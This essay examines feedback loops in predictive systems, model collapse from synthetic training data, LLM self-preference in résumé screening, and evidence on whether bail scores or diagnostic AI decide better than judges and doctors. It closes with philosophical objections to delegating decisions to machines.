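In the urn model, patrols change what the police know about crime but not how much crime there is. Predictions about people, however, often change the outcome itself. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a forecast that a patient will probably die, which may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. If they do and the patient dies, the record appears to confirm the forecast.

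Researchers call this performative prediction. The data come from a distribution D(θ) that depends on the settings θ of the model in use, whereas ordinary machine learning assumes a fixed distribution D. Valdrighi and colleagues write J(φ, θ) for the average error of model θ on the data that arise while model φ is in use. A model θ* is stable if J(θ*, θ) is smallest when θ = θ*. Retraining a stable model on the latest data therefore gives the same model back.

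A hypothetical lender forecasts how many of every 100 borrowers in a group will default, and sets its interest rate accordingly. At the lowest rate 10 would default, and each default in the forecast raises the rate enough to cause another half a default. The average outcome is therefore 10 plus half the forecast. The lender starts with a forecast of 0, sees 10 defaults, and retrains the model to forecast 10. The rate goes up and 15 people default. The next forecasts are 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and they settle at 20, because 10 + 20/2 = 20. The forecast is now right on average, so no accuracy test will detect a problem, even though half of the defaults happen only because the forecast raised the rate.

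Each round of retraining halves the distance to 20. In general, if the outcome averages a + b × forecast, each round multiplies the forecast's distance from a/(1 − b) by b, so the forecasts converge to that value when b is between −1 and 1. With b = 1.2, the forecasts would run 10, 22, 36.4 and keep rising until everyone defaulted.

The general theorem, which Valdrighi and colleagues take from earlier work by Juan Perdomo and others, has a similar form. Retraining converges to a stable model if εβ/γ is less than 1. Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes by one unit, β measures how much the slope of the error changes when the data change, and γ measures how strongly the error curves upwards around its minimum. For the lender, with squared error, β and γ are both 2 and ε is one half, so the ratio is one half.

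Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can also converge under much stronger feedback. Hardt splits the outcome into the stable signal, which does not depend on the model, and a part that the forecast causes. For the lender, the stable signal is 10. If training includes a large enough penalty on big forecasts, retraining converges to a multiple of the stable signal however strong the positive feedback is. The forecasts then rank groups correctly but can be too high. If two groups would have 10 and 15 defaults at the lowest rate, for example, the lender's forecasts settle at 20 and 30. A correct ranking may be good enough for a video site that only wants to put the best clip first, but it does not help borrowers who pay the interest rate for 20 defaults.

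The ranking also depends on everyone being equally sensitive to the forecast. Suppose one group would have 10 defaults at the lowest rate but has little spare money, so its b is 0.6. Another group would have 12 defaults at that rate and has a b of 0.2. By Hardt's formula for unequal feedback, the forecasts settle at 25 for the first group and 15 for the second, so the safer group looks much riskier. Hardt's proofs also assume that every kind of case stays in the data, so they don't cover a bank that stops lending to northerners altogether.

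Two rounds of retraining are enough to measure the feedback. The lender's first forecasts were 0, 10 and 15, a rise of 10 and then of 5. Dividing the second rise by the first gives the strength of the feedback, b, as one half. The lender can then work out that 10 defaults would have happened anyway. Hardt warns that this doesn't work if the economy or the borrowers change in the meantime.

People use some predictions to prevent the predicted outcome, often by design. In another of Fybish and Susnjak's examples, a hospital predicts that a discharged patient is likely to be readmitted and provides follow-up care, which keeps the patient well. This loop helps patients, but retraining the model can undo the benefit. If 40 per cent of a group would return without follow-up and 10 per cent return with it, a model trained on the new records will estimate the group's risk at 10 per cent. If the hospital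 then stops the follow-up, the readmission rate will soon rise back to 40 per cent.

In all these cases, someone can truthfully say that the record is accurate. The borrower did default, and the patient did stay at home. But the record now reflects the lender's prices or the hospital's care as well as the borrower or patient, so it is a mistake to read it as a fact about that person alone.

### Models trained on model-written text

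Language models can create a loop without changing anyone's behaviour, because later models train on what earlier ones wrote. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested this with a small model from Meta. They trained it on a standard collection of text, had it write a replacement for the whole collection, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. The models got worse at predicting the original text and began to produce passages that the first model would never have written. The decline was minor when each new model also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original text.

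Researchers who trained models on the output of earlier models named the resulting degradation model collapse, and found that rare things disappear first. If one case file in 1,000 describes something unusual, like an amputee whose form recorded no foot problems, a random sample of 1,000 files has a 37 per cent chance (0.999^1,000) of missing it. If the sample misses it, a model that reproduces the sample exactly will never write about such a case, so models trained on that model's output cannot learn of it either.

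Many people took this to mean that AI in general would decline. But the main experiment discarded the old data at each step, and Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that in practice data accumulate. They trained series of small language models on children's stories. Errors grew when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old.

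They also proved a version of this for simple linear models. If data are replaced, every generation adds the same amount of error, and the total grows without limit. If data accumulate, the added errors shrink in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and their sum never exceeds about 1.64 times the first. The story experiment is limited as evidence about human data because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" stories. It shows that models can stay close to their starting material, whoever or whatever wrote it.

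Later results differ partly because researchers mean different things by collapse. *Position* (2025) shows that the same experiment can count as collapse under one definition and not under another. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, accumulating data prevents collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero, but that collapse can be arbitrarily fast when those assumptions fail. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. These results are compatible because failing to improve is less severe than getting steadily worse.

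Hardt's analysis also covers language models and shows how long an early error can last. If each round trains on 10 per cent fresh human text and 90 per cent text from the latest model, the distance from human writing halves in about seven rounds. If developers instead keep all the old data and 10 per cent of each addition is human, halving the distance eventually takes about 1,000 times as many rounds. Keeping old data therefore preserves the quality of the starting collection, whether good or bad. The analysis assumes unlimited samples, so it does not account for rare cases being lost by chance.

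Synthetic text can also be useful. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, note that it was central to building reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1. The general decline has not happened, and models have kept improving. For decisions about people, the remaining worry is unusual cases, where an average error rate can hide mistakes.

This route most weakens the claim that a person vouches for the data, since a synthetic record may contain assertions that nobody made. Even the label "human" can mislead, because people hired to annotate training data sometimes hand the work to an AI model, as Kolt and colleagues point out.

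### When one model reads another's text

Machine-written text can affect a decision about someone even when no model is retrained on it. Many job applicants now use language models to write their résumés, and employers use them to screen applicants. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether models favour their own writing. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common, and had each of nine models write a new opening summary from the rest of the résumé. The same model then saw the human summary and its own summary of the same candidate, in random order, and chose the stronger.

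Eight of the nine models preferred their own résumé summaries to the human-written ones. The models' summaries might have been better, so the researchers adjusted for length, vocabulary, tone and similarity to the rest of the résumé. The larger models still favored their own summaries by 67 to 82 percentage points. At 82 points, a model chooses its own summary 91 times in 100. The researchers also compared three models with human judges, and these models tended to choose their own summary even where the judges had preferred the human one.

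The preference may be partly for machine-polished prose in general. When models compared their summaries with those of other models, the results were mixed. GPT-4o, for example, preferred DeepSeek-V3's writing to its own. None of the preferences between models was statistically significant when measured against human judgements of quality. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

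To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues put five candidates into a pool twice, once with a human-written summary and once with a machine-written one, and asked a model to shortlist four of the ten résumés. Across 24 occupations, the machine-written versions were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. Each candidate's two résumés contained the same human-entered career facts, so the difference came from the wording of the summaries.

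Two simple measures reduced the bias. Telling the model to ignore who or what had written the text cut GPT-4o's gap from 82 points to 61 and Llama 3.3's from 79 to 30. A majority vote with two very small models, which showed little self-preference, brought the gaps down to 30 and 23. Letting two weak models outvote a strong one could make the shortlist worse in other ways, so an employer should check the quality of the choices as well as the bias.

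Official records are starting to pass through similar chains. In *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, most of them employees of the police-equipment company Axon, describe a system that drafts police reports from error-prone transcripts of conversations. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) discusses tools used later in the chain, which summarise case files and recommend the next steps in an investigation. It warns that generative models tend to exaggerate the tone of a text, which could amplify slight biases in an officer's wording. Neither paper measures an effect on later charges or bail decisions.

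The same chain could easily form in the housing office. A mother tells her caseworker that she can't share a flat because her son has night terrors. The drafting software writes "client resistant to shared accommodation", and the caseworker signs the note at the end of a long day. The word "resistant" then counts against the mother in the ranking model, even though it came from the software and a human signed the record.

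### Keeping the data informative

Most of the corrections above depend on provenance, a record of where each piece of data came from. The police can discount incidents from a heavily patrolled district only if they know where they sent patrols. The lender needs its old forecasts, and the hospital needs to know who received follow-up care. An organisation should therefore record with each entry who or what wrote it, which model was in use, and what action resulted.

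A housing office has to mark machine-drafted notes at the time, because sorting machine text from human text afterwards is hard. *SynthSentry* (2026), which proposes a detector, points out that earlier studies of model collapse offered no procedure for deciding whether an unlabelled collection is contaminated. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) treats exact separation as unrealistic. The office is better placed than a developer who collects text from the web, because it can mark a note when the caseworker opens it. It should also keep the recording or transcript, or nobody will be able to tell where a word like "resistant" came from.

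Provenance cannot supply outcomes that never occurred, but an organisation can produce some of them by exploring, which means sometimes choosing at random instead of following the score. If LendingClub had lent to a random 1 per cent of the people it refused in 2012, it would have made about 3,400 extra loans. If 30 per cent of those loans had defaulted, it would have known the default rate among refused applicants to within about 1.5 percentage points. It would also have lost money on the defaults and left about 1,000 people with debts they could not pay.

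Deciding some cases by lot is easier to justify when the organisation must refuse someone anyway. The housing office could give 80 of its 100 flats to the top 80 applicants and draw lots for the other 20 among those ranked 81 to 120. If it followed up all 40, it would learn how people near the cutoff get on with and without a flat.

Random choice would be indefensible in some settings, such as withdrawing life support to improve a hospital's data. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) instead uses experts' judgements of how patients would have fared when treatment decisions prevent anyone from observing their recovery. It treats these judgements as imperfect guesses and keeps them separate from known outcomes. A lender can be similarly cautious by using the worst-case method of Valdrighi and colleagues, which assigns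 each refused applicant a range of plausible repayment rates. In their lending simulation, the method performed nearly as well as retraining with every outcome known.

Fresh human data help against both collapse and drift. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that models remain stable if a high enough share of real data stays in the training set. For decisions about people, the data must also be independent of the system. A caseworker who has already seen a low priority score may search less carefully for signs of need, and her notes will then repeat the score even though a human wrote them. The office can avoid this by having her visit the family and write her assessment before she sees the score.

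## Do machines decide better than people?

Suppose the doctors at a hospital miss 40 of every 1,000 dangerous infections and a machine would miss 10. If the hospital insists that doctors decide, 30 more of every 1,000 infected patients go untreated. This is the strongest case for delegation because it relies only on values people already hold, such as keeping patients alive. Anyone who still wants a human to decide would have to justify the extra deaths.

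Insisting on a human can also be expensive or unfair. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies in which judges differed enormously in their asylum decisions, although the courts had assigned the cases at random. They also cite an experiment on bail in which a rule with two factors best described the decisions of about three quarters of the participants, though judges say they weigh many more. People whose freedom depends on which judge is on duty have a legitimate complaint, and a fixed formula would remove it.

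The argument for delegating decisions to machines has two premises. The first is that a decision should go to whoever or whatever makes it best by our own values. The second is that machines make some decisions about people best. Some critics, such as the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, reject the first premise however accurate the machine is. Moor accepted it and thought only evidence could settle the second.

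### Moor's instrumental view

In 1979, Moor proposed that people treat computer decision-making as an instrument and ask, in each situation, whether a computer would serve their goals and values better than a person would. He thought nobody yet knew whether computers would ever match people at most kinds of decision, and he criticised both enthusiasts and sceptics who believed they knew.

The evidence needed to show competence depends on the kind of decision. Moor calls standards clear when anyone can classify each decision as correct or incorrect. Bets on horse races have clear standards, so a bettor who keeps picking winners doesn't need to give reasons. Under fuzzy standards, at least some decisions are hard to classify. Nobody can count a professor's "correct" grades, so we judge the grading by the professor's reasons.

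Moor thought computers could meet fuzzy standards too. His example was MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics using more than 200 if-then rules. A doctor could ask it why it needed a particular fact or how it had reached a conclusion. Experts disagreed about the right treatment in some cases, so MYCIN's record could not be perfectly clear. But in a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75 per cent of its recommendations acceptable.

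Many decisions about people fall between the two kinds. It is clear whether a released defendant returns to court, but less clear whether the judge was right to release her, because someone with a one in ten chance of absconding may abscond after a sensible decision. If the judge jails her, nobody finds out what she would have done. In the housing office, even a complete record of what happened to every applicant would not settle whether a flat should have gone to a family with young children or to a man leaving hospital.

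Moor then rejected three rules that people might use to limit delegation:

- **Computers should never make decisions that humans want to make.** People enjoy running their own lives, and a computer that told them which shoe to put on first would be a pointless intrusion. But if a computer could make certain medical decisions far better than people, the lives saved could outweigh the wish to decide.
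- **Computers should never make decisions that humans can make more competently.** Some work, such as certain factory jobs or long space voyages, is so boring or dangerous that it would be better to accept somewhat worse decisions and spare people from doing it.
- **Computers should never make decisions that humans cannot override.** Suppose computers drive cars with far fewer deaths than people do, and the accident rate soars whenever someone takes over. There is then a strong argument for not letting people take over.

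The first counterexample works as long as the computer really is better. The second is harder to apply to decisions about other people. An astronaut who hands a dull task to a computer shares the risk of its mistakes, but when a housing officer hands over 1,000 tedious files, the applicants suffer if the decisions are worse. The third shows that drivers should not be able to grab the wheel on impulse, but leaves open whether someone should be able to recall the cars. It also depends on our already having good accident figures for both kinds of driving.

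### The decision Moor reserved for people

Moor made one exception, arguing that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values should be, or which take priority. He reasoned that we judge every other decision by these values and have nothing further by which to judge the values themselves. He thought this would restrict computers very little, since people rarely change their basic goals.

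The mention of priorities makes Moor's exception much larger than he supposed. Nearly everyone wants both freedom for defendants before trial and safety for the public, and neither goal has changed much since 1979. But each bail decision gives up some of one for the other. If setting priorities includes making such trade-offs, the exception covers most of the decisions people now want to delegate.

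A narrower reading is that people must decide how to trade their values off against each other, and a machine may then apply that decision. The Public Safety Assessment, the pretrial risk score, can meet this condition. Each jurisdiction adopts its own formula for turning the scores into a recommendation, based on how much risk it will tolerate, so the people who write the formula make the trade-off that the computer applies.

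Loosely worded instructions leave a language model to make value judgments itself. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3, a model from Meta, decide real bail cases. They told the model to release the person if the risk of unnecessary incarceration was too high, and to require cash bail if the risks of a missed court date or a new crime were too high. They did not define "too high" or specify what to do when both conditions applied. The model therefore had to weigh liberty against safety itself, and its decisions were harsher than the judge's.

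The researchers could have put the weights in the prompt, but somebody would first have had to choose them. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) tried to write down what a judge needs to weigh when the only options are release and cash bail and the only bad outcome is a new arrest. They gave a crime after release a weight of 1. Even in a simplified version, they then needed three more weights: one for cash bail itself, one for a crime that happens despite bail, and one for the regret at imposing bail on someone who would not have committed a crime if released. They tested wide ranges of values because choosing the weights is up to the decision-makers.

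Judges don't state these numbers either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe more conservative judges as typically more willing to jail people who would have done no harm, and more progressive judges as more willing to release people who then offend. So without a machine, the priorities often depend on which judge has the case. A formula with published weights may respect Moor's exception better. The exception is still sound, but it requires someone with authority to set the weights rather than leave them to a model by default.

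### The Dane County trial

The second premise needs evidence that machines decide better than people. The best test in a court comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that the assignment period lasted 30 months between 2017 and 2019. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) published the analysis in a journal after releasing a preprint in 2024.

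At a first hearing, a judge in Dane County either releases the arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or sets cash bail. The score rates the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags a risk of new violent crime. A formula turns these ratings into a recommendation. The researchers calculated the recommendation in every case but showed it to the judge in only a random half. The defendants did not know which half they were in.

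The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, and the preprint gives the counts.

| Judge's decision and score's recommendation | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Both cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| Judge signature bond, score cash bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Judge cash bail, score signature bond | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |

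Judges who had not seen the score agreed with it in 69.9 per cent of cases, and judges who had seen it agreed in 75.5 per cent. The difference of about 5.6 percentage points has a standard error of 2.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the judges did not become harsher or more lenient overall, setting cash bail in 25.2 per cent of cases without the score and 25.6 per cent with it.

More agreement is an improvement only if the score is right where the judge would have been wrong. To find out, the researchers counted two kinds of error: releasing someone who then gets into trouble, and setting cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second error directly, but random assignment makes it possible to compare how often it happens in each group, because both groups should contain the same share of people who would behave well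 if released. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and judges without the score release 600 who behave well, while judges with it release 620. The score must then have spared 20 people needless bail, even though nobody knows the total number who would have behaved well.

By this method, showing judges the score made no significant difference to either kind of error or to the total. The result was the same for men and women, and for White and non-White defendants. The judges also were not particularly good at telling when to go against the score.

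The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the score alone had decided. No court had tried this, so they calculated the best and worst results consistent with the data. The table shows roughly how this works. Among cases where the judge had not seen the score, the score would have set bail for 195 people whom the judge released. If a quarter of them were rearrested, which was the average in the trial, about 146 would have faced bail needlessly. The score would also have released 89 people for whom the judge set bail, sparing at most 89 people needless bail. On these figures, it would have imposed at least 57 more needless bails than the judge did. The gap would be smaller if the rearrest rate among the 195 was above average, which it may well have been, since the score had marked them as risky.

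In the full analysis, the score alone would have produced substantially more needless bail than the judge, with no clear reduction in wrongful releases. For non-White defendants, its total error rate for new crimes was also significantly higher, although neither race nor gender is an input. Llama 3, given the same inputs as the score, produced more needless bail in every group the researchers examined.

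This is good evidence against letting this score decide bail, but it comes from a single county and from about 40 per cent of the cases enrolled in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present it as an illustration of their method, not as the final result. It is also weak evidence about current AI. The score is a simple points system, and Llama 3 is an old model that was given only the facts on the score sheet, while the judge could also draw on a hearing.

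### Evidence that judges make avoidable mistakes

An older study, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), points the other way. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on bail cases from New York City, where the law required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial. The courts assigned cases to judges at random, and some judges were much more lenient than others. The researchers could therefore start with the people a lenient judge had released, whose behaviour they knew, and have the model choose the riskiest to jail until it matched a stricter judge's jailing rate. They then compared the model's results with the stricter judge's.

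Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 per cent risk. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk, not just the next riskiest. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge. They were too ready to release high-risk people charged with minor offences, and they treated low-risk people charged with serious offences as dangerous.

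In the simulation, using the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduced the number jailed by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly meant failing to appear in court. These gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges' own decisions, and it did better than the judges at reducing crime. A plausible explanation is that the imitation reproduced the judges' sensible habits without the effects of a bad day.

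These gains are large, but no court tested them by letting the model decide. Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what the judges valued, and estimated that at least 20 per cent of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges' decisions only where such mistakes occurred was a clear improvement, but whether it was better to replace all their decisions depended on one's view of what bail policy should achieve.

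The two findings are compatible, because a judge can decide worse than the best available model and still decide better than the one the court uses. The Dane County researchers tested a simple score that was already in use. Kleinberg and colleagues tested a model that could pick up more complicated patterns and was fitted to cases from the court whose judges it was compared with.

Judges also differ in how well they decide. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) examines 62 judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations, and finds that some did better than the algorithm. The better judges were much less likely to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The worse ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of whether someone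 will misbehave. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider the sample small, but the results suggest that some judges make good use of facts the algorithm lacks, which a comparison between a machine and the average judge would conceal.

The tools in use are only moderately good at distinguishing people who go on to offend from people who don't. Researchers usually measure this with the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who goes on to offend than to one who does not. A coin toss would get 0.5, and a tool with an AUC of 0.70 ranks three in ten such pairs the wrong way round. One systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found values from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools. Another found values for nine sentencing tools from 0.42, which is worse than a coin toss, to 0.82. In studies with more than 500 people, the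 range was 0.57 to 0.75.

In laboratory studies, lay people often get the same short list of facts as the algorithm. They sometimes match it and sometimes do worse. They did well in one well-known experiment where they learned after each case whether they had been right, but considerably worse in studies without this feedback, which judges rarely get.

### Diagnosis by current models

In medicine, the evidence for machines is much stronger and more recent. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which a language model acts as a panel of doctors. The system starts with a patient's first complaint, asks questions, orders tests and makes a diagnosis. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, it correctly diagnosed 83.2 per cent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal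 of Medicine*, compared with 36.1 per cent for generalist physicians. On 325 more ordinary emergency cases, the figures were 80.3 and 46.8 per cent. The tests it ordered for the hard cases also cost less.

Most of this ability came from the underlying models. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that GPT-5 with a short, basic prompt solved 78.9 per cent of the hard cases, at an estimated 8,400 dollars each. Adding Microsoft's system raised accuracy by about four points and saved about 3,000 dollars a case, but did not significantly change accuracy or cost in the emergency cases. It raised the accuracy of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, much more, from 46.4 to nearly 69 per cent. Stronger models have come out since, so these results probably understate what AI can now do.

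The comparison with doctors is less clear. The physicians worked alone, though hospitals usually give cases this hard to specialists or teams, and the study included neither. In an earlier version of the experiment with the same number of journal cases, 21 physicians who could not use the internet averaged 20 per cent, according to Today Headline's *Microsoft AI diagnoses complex medical cases with 85% accuracy, study finds*. Physicians in the 2026 study had textbooks and the internet, according to NDTV's *Microsoft AI Beats Doctors In Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases*. This access may explain part of the rise to 36 per cent, which is still less than half the machine's score, although the two groups of doctors may have differed in other ways.

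Simulated cases also leave out much of a doctor's work. *Microsoft says its AI shows 'higher diagnostic accuracy' than doctors in tests* (2026) explains that a second AI agent answered the system's questions from existing records. Someone had therefore already found and recorded the relevant information. A real patient may forget a symptom or be too embarrassed to mention it, and a doctor may notice something that never gets into a file.

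The journal cases have another limitation, which Microsoft's researchers acknowledged about the earlier version. Every patient had a serious or unusual illness, so the test could not measure how often the system would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone who was healthy or had only a cold. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, but the hospital went on to admit all of those patients.

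Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston plan to test the system on consenting patients alongside their normal care and compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. For now, a hospital has strong reasons to consult such a system on a puzzling case, but much weaker reasons to let it decide which patients in a waiting room can go home.

### What "better" means

A claim that a machine decides better than people depends on a target, a cut-off, and a judgement of how bad each kind of error is. People can agree on the data and still disagree about any of these.

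The target is the outcome that counts as success. In the journal cases, that is a correct diagnosis, but patients also care whether the diagnosis leads to a treatment that helps them. In Dane County, 18 per cent of people missed a court date, 25 per cent were arrested for a new crime, and 5 per cent for a new violent one. A score that is useful for predicting missed court dates may be poor at predicting violent crime.

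Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is especially misleading when the outcome is rare. If 5 per cent of defendants would commit a violent crime after release, a computer that predicts "no violence" for everyone is 95 per cent accurate but useless, because it identifies none of the defendants who would.

A more accurate system can make worse errors. Suppose 1,000 people come to an emergency department with chest pain, and 50 of them are having a heart attack. The machine sends home 20 of the 50 and needlessly admits 30 of the other patients. The doctors send home 5 of the 50 and needlessly admit 95 others. The machine makes 50 errors and is 95 per cent accurate, while the doctors make 100 errors and are 90 per cent accurate. But the machine sends home 15 more people who are having heart attacks.

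Whether the machine or the doctors do better depends on how bad a missed heart attack is compared with a needless admission. If a missed heart attack counts as 1 unit of harm and a needless admission as w, the machine's total harm is 20 + 30w and the doctors' is 5 + 95w. The two are equal when w is 15/65, or about 0.23. So the doctors do better if a missed heart attack is more than about 4.3 times as bad as a needless night in hospital, and almost everyone would say that it is.

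However, the hospital could try a different cut-off before rejecting the machine. Suppose that with a lower cut-off the machine misses only 5 heart attacks and admits 80 healthy people. Its accuracy falls to 91.5 per cent, but it misses no more heart attacks than the doctors and admits fewer healthy people. A fair comparison therefore uses the cut-off that suits the hospital's priorities. If the machine does worse than the doctors at every cut-off, the hospital should keep the doctors.

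Ben-Michael and colleagues made the same kind of calculation for the bail trial. With new crime as the outcome, the judge clearly did better than the score alone if a needless bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who was then arrested. For missed court dates the threshold was 1.63. For violent crime it was only 0.35, so the judge did better even if a violent crime was almost three times as bad as a needless bail. Below these thresholds the data did not clearly show which was better, so the trial can't settle the question for someone who considers a violent crime ten times as bad as a needless bail. The score alone was not clearly better at any weighting the researchers tried.

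A second trial of the same score, in four Utah counties, shows that its effect also depends on the judges. Judges there made the first decision from paper files, without a hearing, and Imai and colleagues found them far harsher than the score. When they did not see the score, judges set cash bail against a recommendation of release in 52.7 per cent of the cases. Seeing the score reduced this to 46.1 per cent. Following the score more often would have meant less cash bail in Utah, but more in Dane County, where the score was harsher than the judges.

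Whether the change in Utah was an improvement depends on how great a burden cash bail is for the people who have to pay it or stay in jail. The greater the burden, the wider the range of other assumptions under which judges did better with the score than without it. A court that considered only new arrests, and not the burden of bail, would have much less reason to show its judges the score.

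## Objections that do not depend on accuracy

Even if a bail program one day outperformed every judge, at every cut-off and under any weighting of the errors, some critics would still object to letting it decide. Suppose Ana and Beth each face a burglary charge, and each has missed two court dates. A judge refuses Ana bail because of the missed dates. A program refuses Beth bail for the same reason, gives it the same weight, and prints the same explanation. Both refusals are correct, since either woman would have fled. If Beth has a complaint that Ana lacks, it must be about who or what made the decision.

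### Bases no person should accept

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, and it disturbed him how seriously people took it. His argument in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) runs roughly as follows:

1. Whatever intelligence a computer has is alien to human concerns.
2. Judges and psychiatrists make decisions about exactly those concerns.
3. So a computer makes such decisions on bases that no person should accept, even when it decides correctly.
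4. Therefore people ought not to give computers these decisions.

Moor replied that this confuses lack of information with lack of competence. An informed doctor from outside a community may treat its members better than anyone inside it, and a computer may be very good at choosing antibiotics though it never has an infection. Moor also objected that Weizenbaum never made clear whether "bases" meant the computer's internal workings or the justifications it could give. If Weizenbaum meant justifications, people can examine them, and a computer might give anything from detailed precedents to a superb theory of justice.

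Beth's case supports Moor. The program refused her bail because she had missed two hearings, a basis nearly everyone accepts, so computers don't "always and necessarily" decide on unacceptable ones. Some programs do, however. One that diagnosed pneumonia from lung scans relied on the word PORTABLE, which the ambulance's scanner stamped on its images. Patients with pneumonia were more likely to arrive by ambulance, so the program did well at the hospital where it was trained. But a doctor who diagnosed by the stamp would deserve the same criticism, and much of what is wrong with the method is that it fails at other hospitals, which is an objection about accuracy.

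Moor's reply has two weak points. It relies on justifications, and a program could attach a good legal argument to a score it had actually based on a postcode. His doctor is also less of an outsider than a computer, because she can feel pain and will die. Weizenbaum could say that a sentencing judge needs that experience of human life to know what a year in prison means. Moor is right that people can test whether a judge without it would decide badly. But if Weizenbaum means that it would be wrong to let a computer decide even if it decided well, he needs a further reason.

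### Acting for moral reasons

Philosophers have looked for that further reason mostly in the debate about autonomous weapons. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that critics have had difficulty explaining why it matters whether a machine or a human combatant does the killing. The best-known attempt is a 2015 paper by Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser:

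1. Whoever decides matters of life and death should act for the right moral reasons, as well as reach the right result.
2. A machine can do what moral reasons require, but it cannot act for those reasons.
3. So there is a serious moral objection to letting a machine decide, even if its decisions are as good as a person's.

They support the first premise with imaginary soldiers. One shoots only legitimate targets but does it out of racial hatred. Another is a sociopath unmoved by moral reasons. Most people would be uneasy about an army that recruited such soldiers on purpose. For the second premise, they argue that treating something as a reason requires attitudes, such as believing that it counts in favour of an action, and that machines have no such attitudes.

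The same paper also argues that programmers would have to reduce moral judgement to a list of rules, and that nobody can. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015) answers that machine learning needs no such list, because a program can infer its own principles from sample cases. Language models have since made this answer much stronger, because they respond in detail to moral problems for which nobody wrote a rule, though that does not show that they act for moral reasons.

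Philosophical Disquisitions also gives an example of the harm that following the main argument could cause, in which a soldier with sound moral judgement picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time and a machine that cannot act for moral reasons does so 5 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, using the soldier instead of the machine would lead to 150 more attacks on the wrong target. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that a large enough advantage in accuracy could outweigh their objection, so they do not support an absolute ban.

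Real soldiers do not always act for the right reasons either. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reason is morally preferable to ordinary troops who might, and that only ideal troops would be better in this respect. The same applies to bail. If the judge cites Ana's missed court dates but is really punishing her for being rude, she has a complaint that Beth could not have.

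Defenders of machine decisions can also reply that the designers' reasons are enough. Robillard, writing on Oxford's *Practical Ethics* blog, argues that a decision procedure has the same moral standing whether software or office workers carry it out, and that unless the machine is a moral agent, we should judge the people who built and used it. If county officials wrote the rule about missed hearings so that trials could go ahead, then Beth's refusal rests on their moral reasons, much as it would if a clerk had applied the rule.

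This works well for Beth, because someone chose the rule that decided her case, but less well for learned weights. Officials had reasons for adopting the system, but nobody had a moral reason for giving a particular fact a particular weight, and nobody thought about the person being judged. Legislators who set a mandatory sentence don't think about the individual defendant either. Anyone who objects to learned weights because nobody considered the individual should have some objection to mandatory sentences too, and many people do.

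Some critics think the decision-maker should suffer personally for the decision. *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) challenges critiques of this kind, including the claim that a decision to use lethal force requires a combatant to suffer psychologically and risk sacrifice. In court, the equivalent claim would be that a judge who jails someone ought to feel distress over it. But it is hard to see how the judge's distress helps Ana unless it makes the judge more careful, and in that case the benefit should show up in the quality of the decisions.

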